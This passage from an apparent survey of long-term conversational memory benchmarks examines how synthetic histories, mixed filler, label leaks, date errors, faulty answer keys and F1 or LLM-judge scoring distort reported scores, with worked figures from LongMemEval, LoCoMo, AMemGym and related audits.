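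Stating a fact only once, as LongMemEval tries to do, makes a test harder than real use. In real conversations, REALTALK's pairs returned to topics six to eight times, and Sumida and colleagues' users repeated themselves to the companion. LoCoMo may be easier than LongMemEval in this respect. Its speakers express a lot of empathy, so their replies probably repeat the news they respond to, which leaves another copy of the fact in the history.

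Wordier conversations could make a memory test easier or harder. More words give a search program more to match, but they also lengthen the history and surround each fact with details irrelevant to the test questions.

Simulated conversations lack corrections and unfinished business, which mostly makes the test easier for the system. A simulated user who promises to follow the assistant's travel plan clearly records an intention. Most people in Wang and colleagues' study gave no feedback, so a system reading their chats later could not tell whether someone took a planned trip. Real chat histories contain many plans that the user never mentions again. A good assistant should treat such a plan as uncertain, but a benchmark can hardly include a question about it unless its builder knows what happened.

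Similar names and events probably make artificial histories harder for memory systems. The task studies didn't count names, but they found that simulated users vary less than real people, and a model asked to invent hundreds of lives is likely to reuse common surnames, hobbies and crises. LongMemEval combines several of these lives into one person's history. If two of them include a manager called Rachel, the system has to tell apart two people whom a real user would seldom confuse. Near-duplicates can mislead a search even when they don't change the answer.

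In most synthetic histories, the gaps between sessions appear only in the dates. A session dated three weeks after the last one reads the same as one dated the next morning, because the model that wrote it had no events from those weeks to refer to. People returning after a break may write "it went fine" and expect the listener to know what "it" is. Such a message gives a search program few words to match. In Behnam and colleagues' data, a word-matching search placed a needed message among its top five results for only 24.8% of the items whose evidence was outside the current thread.

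In the same data, purpose-written questions are easier to handle than real messages. A detector that judged whether a message or question called for memory scored 0.802 on written questions and 0.546 on people's own messages, where 0.5 is chance. Behnam and colleagues attribute the gap to written questions sharing more words with their evidence. The gap would remain even if the history were entirely real, because it concerns how the request arises.

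These effects can't simply be added up. To measure their net effect, researchers would need people and models to convey the same facts over the same period, and would then have to ask the same questions about both sets of conversations. For simulated users in general, Zhou and colleagues recommend a less demanding check, in which researchers test many systems with simulators and then repeat a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. A memory benchmark could do the same with a few dozen histories.

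### Scripts, public logs and disguised logs

Television scripts offer long, human-written dialogue about the same characters. DialSim, a 2024 benchmark, uses transcripts of about 350,000 tokens and tests the system under time pressure, as in a live conversation. Several characters talk at once, so the system must also track who knows what. Pakhomov and colleagues argue that scripted entertainment is a poor guide to conversations between a user and an assistant. Scriptwriters choose events for an audience, and characters seldom mention routine details such as a dentist's appointment unless the plot needs them. Another disadvantage is that a model may already know a popular show's story from its training data.

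Public chatbot logs contain real requests, but most of the conversations are short and anonymous. Liu and colleagues kept only conversations with at least four turns on one task, and they warn that the logs may not represent current use. AlpsBench assembles 2,500 longer sequences from WildChat. These sequences keep the users' own words, but someone has to write the memory questions afterwards.

A compromise is to generate conversations from patterns in real ones. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) starts from a month of chats between real users and fictional characters. Software extracts personas, interaction habits and the course of each relationship, and a model writes new dialogue from these without receiving the raw logs. The benchmark has 4,617 turns and 511 factual questions. Its relationships should develop more plausibly than invented ones, but a model still writes the dialogue, so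 it may well differ from real conversation in length, tone and clarity.

### When another model has written the assistant's side

LongMemEval's evidence sessions contain replies from Llama 3 70B, and every system is tested on the same text. A system asked which restaurant the assistant recommended must therefore remember a recommendation it never made. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, because the conversation follows from another assistant's choices. Better-written dialogue wouldn't remove this limitation, and transcripts of real users have it too.

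Those choices affect what there is to remember. An assistant that asks whether Ana still lives in Porto might learn of her move weeks before one that only supplies the packing list. Poor memory also changes a real conversation. When one of Sumida and colleagues' users asked the companion about their earlier conversation about Brittany, it replied that they hadn't discussed it. A user might then explain everything again or give up on the subject. In a fixed transcript, the user can't react to the tested system's forgetting.

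Most memory benchmarks are limited to fixed text. *MemGym* (2026), which tests agents' memory, lists the dialogue benchmarks LoCoMo, LongMemEval, MemoryAgentBench and MemoryBench as non-interactive. Fixed text is easy to reuse, it gives every system the same input, and its evidence labels remain valid.

Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, let the tested system take part. Their method works as follows:

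1. Draw 20 invented user profiles and write ten multiple-choice questions for each, such as requests for personal advice.
2. List the facts about the user on which each answer depends, and schedule changes to them over ten periods, each prompted by a life event.
3. Have GPT-4.1 play the user. It opens each session with a prepared line that reveals some of the facts, then responds to whatever the tested assistant writes.
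4. Ask all ten questions at the start and after every period. The correct choice can change as the user's life does.

A memory score places the result between guessing and perfect knowledge of the user. Let $A$ be the share of questions the assistant answers correctly, $G$ the share that guessing would get right, and $P$ the share the same assistant gets right when it receives the relevant facts directly. The memory score is then

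$$\frac{A-G}{P-G}.$$ If guessing gives 25%, perfect information 85% and the tested system 40%, its memory score is 0.25.

To find out whether participation matters, Cheng and colleagues also gave the systems fixed conversations that GPT-4.1 had held with the simulated users. They compared ten memory set-ups, all with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader. These are six of them, with each one's rank among the ten in brackets:

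| Set-up | System takes part | System reads fixed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in an external store, 30 fetched | 0.291 (1st) | 0.253 (4th) |
| Notes in an external store, 10 fetched | 0.275 (3rd) | 0.273 (1st) |
| Notes in an external store, 50 fetched | 0.251 (6th) | 0.248 (5th) |
| Search over the raw text | 0.227 (8th) | 0.241 (6th) |
| Whole history in the context window | 0.203 (9th) | 0.198 (10th) |
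| Notes kept in the context window | 0.172 (10th) | 0.199 (9th) |

Nine of the ten set-ups ranked differently on the fixed conversations than in the interactive test. A developer using the fixed conversations to choose how many notes to fetch would pick 10, but 30 did better in the interactive test. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a memory system's notes depend on how its assistant converses, so another model's conversations are a poor substitute. The two rankings still broadly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The scores differ by at most 0.038 and come from only 20 invented users, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

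Rankings changed less for language models without a memory system, which had the history in their context window. Six of the eight models kept their rank, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1, which were two ranks apart, swapped places. Flash-Lite scored 0.269 when it took part in the conversations and 0.204 on the fixed ones. A fixed transcript seems a reasonable approximation for choosing between such models.

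In interactive benchmarks, each assistant's replies become part of the history it is tested on. In AMemGym's standard version, the average conversation ranged from 60,000 to 140,000 tokens depending on the model. If an assistant writes longer replies, a lower score could reflect the longer history as well as weaker memory. The same thing would happen in ordinary use, so the result is realistic, but the two causes are harder to separate.

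*CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that call software tools, warns that fixed conversations can also inflate scores on later turns, because the model can use correct earlier replies in the transcript as examples to copy. The effect is probably smaller in memory tests, since the final question usually asks for a fact that the model can't get by copying the style of earlier replies.

AMemGym removes the fixed transcript but keeps the simulated user. Annotators gave its conversations an average score of 99.1% for conveying the intended facts, so its simulated users still state facts clearly, which real users often fail to do. Sumida and colleagues' study avoided both problems because real people talked to the system whose memory was being tested. However, the benchmark they released consists of 72 moments from those conversations, so later systems are again tested on a fixed transcript.

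## What errors and giveaways come from mixing and editing the material?

Every LongMemEval history mixes simulated evidence sessions, which people corrected by hand, with simulated filler and chats from public collections. Because nobody wrote these pieces to fit together, a filler session can contradict the evidence, differ from it in style, or have a date that doesn't match its text. The answer key can also contain human errors. Any of these defects can raise or lower a system's score without any change in how well it remembers.

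### Filler that contradicts the evidence

A system under test has to treat every session in the history as coming from one user. Suppose the invented user's history also contains a borrowed chat, dated 10 April, in which a stranger asks for help with a birthday message to a sister in Lisbon. If the user asks on 20 April which city her sister lives in, "Lisbon" would be a reasonable answer, but it would be marked wrong because the answer key has "Valencia".

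Mixing in other sessions is more likely to spoil some questions than others. A filler session spoils a question about a sister's city only if it mentions a sister's home, but any filler session that mentions another doctor's visit spoils a question about how many doctors the user visited. An abstention question is spoiled if any session mentions the information that should be missing.

*MEME* (2026), a benchmark about facts that change and depend on one another, takes part of its filler from LongMemEval-S and checked how often this filler clashed with the facts it planted. For each personal fact that could occur in the test, it searched for the ten closest filler sessions and had GPT-4o-mini judge each pair. The model flagged 121 of 1,130 sessions (10.7%), mostly for contradictions. In one case, the planted fact said the user's home was a one-bedroom apartment, but in the filler the user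 was redoing the yard of a family home owned with siblings.

This rate is too high for a single LongMemEval question, because the 121 sessions clash with something on a long list of possible facts about work, health, family and hobbies. The judge was also strict, since someone can live in an apartment and still own part of a family home. But clashes don't have to be common to matter, because a longer history has more chances to contain one. If a share $p$ of filler sessions clashes with a given question, and a history has $n$ randomly chosen filler sessions, the chance of at least one clash is

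$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each filler session independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance $p$ of interfering with a question, the chance that at least one does is 4.7% for a history with 48 filler sessions and 39% for one with 498. Scores would then fall as the histories grew, even if the systems remembered equally well at both lengths. To attribute a lower score to length alone, a builder needs filler that doesn't interfere.

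In September 2025 Wu and colleagues released a new version of LongMemEval's histories. They said this was to prevent "interference on answer correctness" and linked to a spreadsheet that logs the changes. According to the notes on a copy hosted by Hugging Face, the main difference is that the new version leaves out noisy sessions that interfered with the answers. In the announcement, Wu and colleagues mention only the history sessions, which gives no reason to think that the answer key changed too, and they don't report how much the cleaning affected scores.

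The project's page now directs users to the cleaned files, but results from the original version are still cited, including the 60.6% that GPT-4o scored on the full histories in 2024. Later papers don't always specify which version they used. Chanhnourack's system scored 479 and 475 out of 500 on the cleaned file, and he compared it with a rival called Chronos that scored 478. He notes that the Chronos paper doesn't identify its version, so the two systems may have been tested on different histories.

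Other builders use a topic filter to try to prevent clashes. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark that adds images and other media to conversations, takes its filler from the 20,000 UltraChat and 9,149 ShareGPT chats that Wu and colleagues released. It excludes any filler session that mentions a person or thing in the evidence. This removes most clashes, but also harmless sessions that would have made the search harder. For example, if no filler session mentions Ana, a search for "Ana" leads straight to the evidence.

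*VoxMem* (2026), a test of memory for spoken conversations, avoids this by reusing the evidence sessions of one question as distractors for another. A session qualifies only if it suits the question's topic and contains no fact that bears on the answer. *VoxMem* also limits how often a session can recur and adds ordinary filler from an existing collection. Unlike a topic filter, this method requires a person or model to check each pairing.

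Shared names are a milder problem that few filters catch. *MEME*'s judge removed a software chat that mentioned a Chris Chen because the planted team leader was Sarah Chen. LongMemEval's backgrounds include at least two Rachels, the marketing specialist's manager and someone who helps the user find a house. Its simulated filler comes from the backgrounds of other attributes, so both Rachels could appear in one history.

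### Can a system spot the evidence by its style?

Pakhomov and colleagues say a system might recognise LongMemEval's evidence by its style because the filler is borrowed, and they call this a critical flaw. They do not measure how much a system could gain from this on LongMemEval.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because half of LongMemEval's filler comes from the same kind of self-chat as the evidence. Suppose a history has 50 sessions, of which two are evidence, 24 are simulated filler and 24 are borrowed. A detector that recognised every borrowed chat would still leave 26 candidates. If a system then chose ten of $n$ candidates at random, the chance of getting both evidence sessions would be

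$$\frac{10\times 9}{n(n-1)},$$

which is 3.7% for all 50 sessions and 13.8% for the remaining 26. Recognising the style would help, but a system that relied on it would still fail most questions. The objection applies with more force to *MOSAIC*, whose official release has no simulated filler. There, a detector of borrowed text could in principle discard all the filler at once.

Subtler clues could also distinguish the evidence from simulated filler. Annotators rewrote parts of about 70% of the evidence sessions, while a program picked the filler from existing material, so the hand-editing may have left detectable differences. The evidence also tends to appear early in a session. The preview of the Hugging Face copy shows the opening message of an evidence session for five questions. Four of these messages contain the evidence, and in three of them it follows the words "By the way". One user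 asks for a good car detailer and then mentions in passing that the car had its first service on 15 March.

A system that stores only the opening message of each chat would therefore keep much of the evidence, but it would serve a real user poorly, since they might mention a new address at the end of a long conversation. Placing evidence early also favours any search program that reads only the beginning of a long session. The phrase "By the way" is a less useful clue, because the simulated filler chats also start from background facts, and their users probably mention them in the same way.

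In four of the worked examples in *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of chats with images, seven of the ten text-only evidence messages contain the same phrase, "Speaking of which". The phrase would give the evidence away only if it were rarer in the filler, and the worked examples can't be used to check this because they show only evidence. For LongMemEval, the direct test would be to withhold the question and measure how often a classifier still picks out the evidence sessions.

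Systems trained on a benchmark's own labels are the most likely to pick up such habits. In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose which retrieved messages to keep, using 360 of LongMemEval's 500 questions and rewarding it for keeping the messages labeled as evidence. Training raised accuracy on 100 other LongMemEval questions from 0.41 to 0.85. On LoCoMo, which was not used in training, accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.68.

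The larger gain on LongMemEval could mean that the model learned the style of LongMemEval's evidence, or it could come from learning the output format. Before training, the model produced correctly formatted decisions for only 39.7% of its inputs on LongMemEval, compared with 62.2% on LoCoMo, so it had more to gain on LongMemEval from learning the format alone. A larger model scored 0.93 on the same 100 questions without any such training, so high scores on LongMemEval don't depend on learning its style, but the experiment can't rule out that the small model did learn it.

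The most thorough fix is to generate filler and evidence with the same process, as ConvoMem does. Some differences remain, because only an evidence session has to contain a particular message. *MEME* uses made-up names in its planted facts so that a model can't know the answers from training, but a user who says "I drive a Zyvanta Sedan" is conspicuous among LongMemEval's chats.

### Labels in the released files

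LongMemEval's files also contain much plainer giveaways. The identifiers of evidence sessions begin with "answer_", as in "answer_4be1b6b4_2", while those of borrowed filler sessions begin with "sharegpt_" or "ultrachat_". Messages that hold the evidence have an extra field, "has_answer", set to true. The identifiers of abstention questions end in "_abs", which shows that the right response is to admit not knowing.

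Researchers need these labels to score retrieval, and the labels cause trouble only if they reach the system under test, which can easily happen by accident. A developer who saves each session with its identifier and passes both to the reader reveals where the answer is. Replacing the identifiers with random ones before the test prevents this, as does deleting the extra field.

Chanhnourack ran checks of this kind on his own system. He renamed the question identifiers and shuffled the reference answers, and confirmed that neither change affected the text his software passed to the reader. He didn't publish the source code for this part, so others can't verify the result for themselves.

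He also found a leak that renaming would not stop. In one set of runs the reader had access to tools, and in 28 of the 1,000 sessions that produced a scored answer it looked for material outside its prompt. One web search returned a public discussion thread that quoted the question's expected answer. People open such threads to report faulty items, so correcting an answer key in public also makes the answers easier to find. Excluding the 28 answers raised the score only from about 92.6% to 92.8%, but a reader that searched more persistently could gain much more.

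### Dates that don't fit the text

Wu and colleagues define the question's date as later than the last session. The Hugging Face copy's preview shows ten temporal questions, and six of them break this rule by a matter of hours:

| Question, shortened | Time of the question | Times of the evidence sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Did I attend the time-management workshop or the Python webinar first? | 28 May 2023, 06:47 | 07:17 and 21:04 |
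| Did I get the Samsung phone or the Dell laptop first? | 15 March 2023, 03:53 | 00:56 and 10:31 |
| Did I start the tomatoes or the marigolds first? | 10 March 2023, 02:46 | 00:33 and 08:29 |
| How many days before the team meeting was the workshop? | 13 January 2023, 19:39 | 18:07 and 21:38 |
| How many days after starting with Rachel did I find a house? | 2 March 2022, 11:02 | 04:59 and 22:25 |
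| How many days passed between Holi and the Sunday mass? | 26 March 2023, 21:19 | 10:07 and 22:45 |

For all ten questions, the evidence sessions have the same date as the question, but for six, some of the evidence is timestamped after the question. Probably someone fixed the date and a program filled in a random time of day, which would also explain why users chat at 04:59 and 01:51. A model that reads the whole history will probably ignore the mismatch. A memory system that searches only what the user said before the question, a sensible rule in a real product, would discard that evidence.

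These questions depend on dates that users mention in their messages, such as 20 February for the Samsung phone. A system can answer many of the questions without using the session dates, although a temporal question should also test whether it can use them.

Dates in the text can also conflict with the calendar. In one question, dated Monday 20 February 2023, the user asks how many days passed between a Sunday mass and an Ash Wednesday service. Ash Wednesday that year was two days later, on 22 February. The answer key gives 30 days and also accepts 31 as a count that includes the last day. But 30 days after a Sunday is a Tuesday, so the key's main answer can't be right if the mass was on a Sunday and the service on a Wednesday.

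The Holi question has a similar fault. Holi fell on 8 March in 2023, so the answer key's 21 days would put the mass on 29 March, a Wednesday three days after the question's date. The user's messages presumably mention dates that produce the key's figures. A system that copies those dates will be marked correct, but one that checks them against a calendar may not be.

Chanhnourack describes a case where this affected a score. On 26 February 2023, the user asks about money spent on workshops, having mentioned in the past tense paying $500 to attend one on 15 and 16 March. The answer key includes that fee in its total of $720. One reader model left the fee out in both of its runs because the workshop was still to come, and was marked wrong each time. Another model included it and matched the key.

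The random May dates that LongMemEval uses by default cause trouble for questions with phrases such as "last week". One question asks how many hours of jogging and yoga the user did last week, and the correct answer is listed as half an hour. Hindsight took last week to mean 22 to 28 May, found a 30-minute jog on 20 May, and answered that the user had recorded no completed sessions that week. The scorer marked this wrong. The listed answer seems to count the jog. If so, the random date put the jog outside the week the question is about.

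Crowding also makes dates less useful. The default of 500 sessions in one month is already about 16 chats a day. The temporal questions above can be far more crowded, because every session shuffled between two pieces of evidence must get a time between theirs, and on average a third of the history lies between two randomly placed sessions. If LongMemEval-M keeps the times shown for the Samsung question, about 166 chats would have to fit between 00:56 and 10:31, or one every three and a half minutes, so knowing the day something happened would hardly narrow the search.

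Some of these problems are easy to fix. A program can confirm that every evidence session comes before the question, extract the dates mentioned in each session, and reject any session date that would put a past event in the future. *VoxMem* already checks that the times of its filler sessions fit the rest of the history. LoCoMo and BEAM place events on a timeline before a model writes any dialogue, which prevents many such conflicts, though LoCoMo's answer key has date errors.

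### Wrong answers in LoCoMo's key

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports 99 errors that affect scores among LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions (6.4%). Penfield Labs sells a memory product, so it has an interest in how people view the benchmarks that rank such products. But it published all 99 cases with its method and scripts, so anyone can check them against the conversations. Its examples show three ways an answer key can be wrong.

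One reference answer in LoCoMo is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker in the conversation writes only "this beauty", and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in the search terms for the picture, which LoCoMo stores in a separate field that memory systems don't receive. Whoever wrote the answer apparently used information that wasn't in the conversation.

Another answer depends on the date of "last Saturday", written on a Thursday. It should be the Saturday five days earlier, but the answer key gives the Sunday, so a system that calculates the date correctly is marked wrong.

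In 24 questions, the answer key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. The two friends often discuss the same subjects, so an annotator could easily make this mistake. A system that keeps track of who said what would point out that the question names the wrong person. That would be right on an adversarial question, but on these 24 the system loses a mark for it.

A perfect system would match the answer key on 1,441 of the 1,540 questions, so Penfield Labs puts the highest possible score at about 93.6%. A system could score higher if it made the same mistakes as the key, or if a lenient LLM judge accepted answers that differ from the key.

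Yu and colleagues examined the last two of LoCoMo's ten conversations while checking their judge's decisions. Three expert annotators compared the answers with the complete history and found that 19 of 314 reference answers, or 6.1%, had the wrong person, the wrong date or a claim about time that the conversation didn't support. The close match with 6.4% is partly luck, since two conversations are a small sample, but the researchers had no product to sell and found the same kinds of error. They reported no faulty reference answers among the 100 LongMemEval questions they audited in the same way.

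Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, repeat the 6.4% estimate and add that they had found many of the errors themselves before reading it. They work for xmemory, which also sells a memory system. They also object that some answers were never in the conversation. One question asks what John's financial status might be, and the answer key gives "Middle-class or wealthy". The labelled evidence is a message in which John tells Maria that his kids have so much and others don't. The answer is a fair guess, but a system could store the message perfectly and still reasonably decline to infer his income.

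LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions have a different fault. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) reports that 444 of them have an empty reference answer, because the right response is to decline. This is harmless if the scoring program treats an empty reference as an instruction to decline, but the program Tanguturi examined, distributed with the memory system Mem0, marks every reply to these questions wrong. A system that correctly declines therefore gets the same zero as one that invents an answer.

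The best possible score with this program on all 1,986 questions is 1,542, or 77.6%. Tanguturi published a five-line correction. He also promotes a rival benchmark from his own company, but anyone can confirm the fault by reading the program. Many researchers avoid the fault by leaving out the adversarial questions, but then they don't test whether a system invents memories.

Errors also spread when one benchmark reuses another. LoCoMo-Plus, which adds questions about what a user's remarks imply, contains all 1,540 original questions unchanged, along with the 99 errors that Penfield Labs found.

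### Disputed answers in LongMemEval

LongMemEval's answer key appears to be much cleaner. Chanhnourack, whose company sells a memory product called Archivist, lists eight questionable answers out of 500 and considers only one plainly wrong. That answer gives 15 weeks between two events that the user dated 81 days (11 weeks and 4 days) apart. The other seven, including the $720 workshop total, depend on how one reads the question, and he finds reasonable arguments on both sides for six of them.

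He found these eight by examining questions that his system got wrong with one reader model. There may be more, because this method would miss an incorrect key that his system happened to match. Chronos's developers report a defect in another question, which his system also missed in all four of its main runs. He worked from the cleaned histories, so the 15-week error remained after the September 2025 release.

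His own list needed correcting too, because an auditor can miss a passing remark in a long history just as a memory system can. He first classed the workshop total as plainly wrong, believing the user never mentioned a $500 fee. When he searched the published text again, he found the sentence and moved the question to the disputed group.

### What hand-editing repairs and what it adds

People catch errors that automatic checks tend to miss, such as a simulated user who starts acting as the assistant or a contradiction between two LoCoMo sessions. A model that checks another model's work is likely to overlook mistakes that both would make.

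The drawback is that a few people's judgement decides many borderline cases. Three researchers did most of the manual work on LongMemEval, and they were inconsistent about accepting alternative answers. Five of the ten temporal questions in the Hugging Face copy ask for a number of days. Four of the keys also accept a count that includes the last day, such as 8 instead of 7, but the fifth lists only "4 days". A system that always counts the last day would be right on four of these questions and wrong on the other. Another key gives 15 hours for driving to three destinations and also accepts 30 hours for the round trip. Each alternative is sensible, but whether a key includes one seems to depend on whether an editor thought of it.

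Labels can also stop matching the text. When an annotator moves a fact to another message or rewrites the message that contains it, the evidence label, reference answer and session date stay the same unless someone updates them. The Ferrari answer shows how a dataset's descriptions of the same thing can differ, since the search terms for the picture were more specific than its caption.

LongMemEval's evidence-only material has had problems of this kind. For *Context Rot*, Hong and colleagues made a cleaned copy, also hosted on Hugging Face. They removed ambiguous questions and repaired the shortened version so that the text contained everything needed for a full answer. Their copy is separate from the September 2025 release, so two datasets are now called cleaned LongMemEval, and they differ in both questions and text.

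The evidence-only score is a useful warning because missing evidence and wrong answer keys both lower it. Yu and colleagues gave a reader only the messages that LoCoMo labels as evidence for each of their 314 questions. The judge accepted 75% of the reader's answers, and the score rose to 82% after people corrected the judge's mistakes. The 19 faulty keys could explain about a third of the 18 points still missing. The rest comes from the reader's errors and from questions whose labelled messages make sense only with the surrounding conversation.

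Builders can catch much of this by rerunning their automatic checks after the last manual edit. ConvoMem's program confirms that each evidence message appears word for word in its conversation, and a similar check would find a label that no longer matches an edited message. Several strong models can then answer every question from the labelled evidence alone. Where they agree with one another but not with the answer key, a person should reread the conversation. This would probably have exposed the 15-week answer, because the 81 days can be calculated from just the two dates the user mentioned.

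## How are answers scored, and how precise are the scores?

Testers score a system's reply by counting the words it shares with a reference answer or by asking a language model whether the two match. Researchers can also score a memory system's search separately from its reply. All of these scores depend on settings that published tables often leave out, and a score based on a few hundred questions has a sizeable margin of error.

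### Word overlap

The usual measure of word overlap is token F1, where a "token" is simply a word after a program has removed capitals and punctuation. Precision $P$ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the reply. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, give an example in which the reference answer is "Sweden". The reply "Sweden" scores 1, while "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 because its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1. Many scoring programs first delete articles such as "the", which would raise the second score to 0.50.

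The measure penalises length and can favour a wrong reply over a right one. For the invented user whose sister moved to Valencia, the reference answer is "Valencia":

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Porto or Valencia | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| She lives in Valencia now | 1/5 | 1 | 0.33 | Yes |

If the reference answer were "Ana lives in Valencia", the wrong reply "Ana lives in Porto" would score 0.75, while the correct reply "Valencia" would score only 0.40.

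F1 also handles missing answers badly. In *MemRR* (2026), a benchmark of memory for text and images, F1 is 0 if either the system's answer or the reference answer is empty, but not both. Under this rule, a system that said it couldn't answer would score 0 on LoCoMo's adversarial questions with empty reference answers.

These effects don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the full LoCoMo conversations and changed only the prompt that asks for the answer. Its average F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The 34-point range therefore comes from how the model phrased its answers.

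Chanhnourack's audit of his own memory system, published in September 2026 and revised in October, contains a similar case. He compared the system's full output with a simpler selection of sessions on LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions. When he scored complete replies, the full output scored 2.0 F1 points higher in one run and 0.7 higher in another. When he scored only the final line, which held the answer, the differences were −0.04 and −0.70, and he withdrew his earlier interpretation. The 95% interval for the 2.0-point gain ran from 1.5 to 2.5, so a significance test alone would have shown an improvement even though the answers were no better.

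Most recent papers on memory systems use an LLM judge for their main score. In *REMem* (2026), people graded 100 LoCoMo answers and marked 71 correct. The judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.83, compared with 0.55 for F1.

### What an LLM judge counts as correct

An LLM judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and labels the reply correct or wrong. The score is the percentage of replies labeled correct, so it depends heavily on the judge's instructions.

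For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge and change its instructions with the type of question:

| Type of question | Rule for the judge |
|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning | Accept a count of days, weeks or months that is off by one |
| Knowledge update | Accept a reply that also mentions the old fact, as long as it gives the current one as the answer |
| Preference | Accept a reply that uses the user's information correctly, even if it doesn't cover the whole rubric |
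| Most others | Reject a reply that gives only part of the required information |

The off-by-one rule makes up for answer keys that are inconsistent about counting the last day, but it also accepts some real errors. For the question about the museum visit five months ago, a reply of "four months" would count as correct.

Wu and colleagues checked the judge on 30 GPT-4o answers and 30 Llama 3.1 8B answers for each of the seven question types. Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model. The judge graded 206 of GPT-4o's 210 answers correctly (98%) and 204 of Llama's 210 (97%). Its worst results were 27 out of 30, on GPT-4o's preference answers and on Llama's abstention answers. With so few answers, a score of 27 out of 30 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 74% to 97%.

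Some checks are much smaller. For *EverMemOS* (2026), a memory system, five people each graded the same 25 answers from LoCoMo and 25 from LongMemEval. The paper reports 98.4% agreement with the judge on LoCoMo. That is consistent with 123 of 125 individual gradings, but they cover only 25 different answers.

LoCoMo has no standard judge. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reprints a prompt based on those of EverMemOS and Mem0. Under this prompt, the judge should be "generous" and accept any reply that "touches on the same topic" as the reference answer. The prompt's example is a question about what the user got on a trip to Hawaii, with the reference answer "A shell necklace".

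In its audit of LoCoMo, Penfield Labs tested GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using the prompts from published evaluations. Penfield generated a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions, on the right topic but without the details asked for. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. When the wrong answers contained a specific error, such as the wrong name or date, the judge caught about 89%.

Both figures can be true because they cover different kinds of wrong answer. "You got a coffee mug" contradicts the reference answer, so the judge can easily detect the error. "You brought back a souvenir" omits the detail but is on topic and contradicts nothing, so under its instructions the judge should accept it. The judge can also agree closely with people on ordinary replies if few of those replies are vague. In *REMem*'s check, the judge accepted only five of the 29 answers that people had marked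 wrong, though its prompt may have been stricter than those Penfield Labs tested.

How much a lenient judge distorts a score therefore depends on how a system fails. Suppose system A answers 60% of the questions correctly, 30% vaguely and 10% with a specific error. With Penfield Labs' acceptance rates, and assuming the judge accepts every correct answer, A scores

$$60 + 0.63\times30 + 0.11\times10 \approx 80.$$

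System B answers 70% of questions correctly, 5% vaguely and 25% with a specific error. It scores about 76, lower than System A, although it answers more questions correctly. This prompt favours memory systems that find the right conversation but lose the details, because they would tend to give vague answers.

The judge accepted 63% of one kind of deliberately bad answer. Penfield Labs concludes from this that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted, which goes too far because an acceptance rate isn't a margin of error.

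Other papers instruct the judge to do the opposite. Under the LoCoMo prompt in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a reply scores 0 if it is too vague to be equivalent to the reference answer. Two papers can therefore both report "LoCoMo accuracy" but score the same souvenir reply differently. According to *Synthius-Mem* (2026), the developers of one memory system use a five-point scale, and the developers of another haven't published their judge's prompt.

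*Synthius-Mem* also contains an example of very lenient scoring. A LoCoMo question asks what setback Melanie faced in October 2023, and the reference answer is that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. The system's reply describes a serious car accident on a family trip to the Grand Canyon. The paper presents this reply as correct and unfairly penalised by F1, on the grounds that both answers describe the same event. But the reply doesn't mention an injury or pottery, and nothing in the two answers shows that the event is the same.

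Longer replies lower F1 but can raise a judge's score. *MemLens* compared its judge's verdicts with fixed rules on 12,234 items whose answers a program can check. On 5.4% of items the judge accepted an answer that failed the rules, and on 1.0% it rejected an answer that passed. Under the rules, the top of the ranking stayed the same, but three systems that wrote long justifications dropped out of the top ten.

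### Changing the judge or repeating the judgement

Researchers can also test a judge by giving the same answers to another model. *Where to Look and What to Use* does this for four memory systems on LongMemEval-S, with these scores in per cent:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoc | 68.4 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| MemGAS | 60.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
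| MemSkill | 59.1 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Memory-R1 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

All four judges rank the systems in the same order, but MemGAS leads MemSkill by 1.1 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 5.0 with GPT-5. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) compares three methods on 100 questions and also reports that the same method came first with all four judges, although some judges were stricter than others.

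When two systems score close together, changing the judge can reverse their ranking. Chanhnourack gave the same selected sessions to two readers, Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-4o as judge accepted 479 of Opus's 500 answers and 474 of Sol's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 469 and 471. Both judges put Opus ahead on the 470 answerable questions. The reversal came from the 30 abstention questions, where GPT-4o accepted 27 of Opus's answers and Sonnet only 20. Abstention is hard to judge because a reader may correct a question's false premise and then answer the corrected question, and judges differ on whether they count that as declining.

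The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. When Chanhnourack had GPT-4o judge the 500 Opus answers a second time, with the same prompts and model version, three verdicts changed. Two went from correct to wrong and one from wrong to correct, so the score fell from 479 to 478.

He later had GPT-4o judge 144 of the saved answers to knowledge-update questions three times with each of two prompts. With each prompt, the three verdicts on every answer agreed. However, GPT-4o marked one answer wrong all three times with one prompt, although it had marked that answer correct with the same prompt a month earlier. Repeating the judgement on a single day can therefore miss changes over a longer period.

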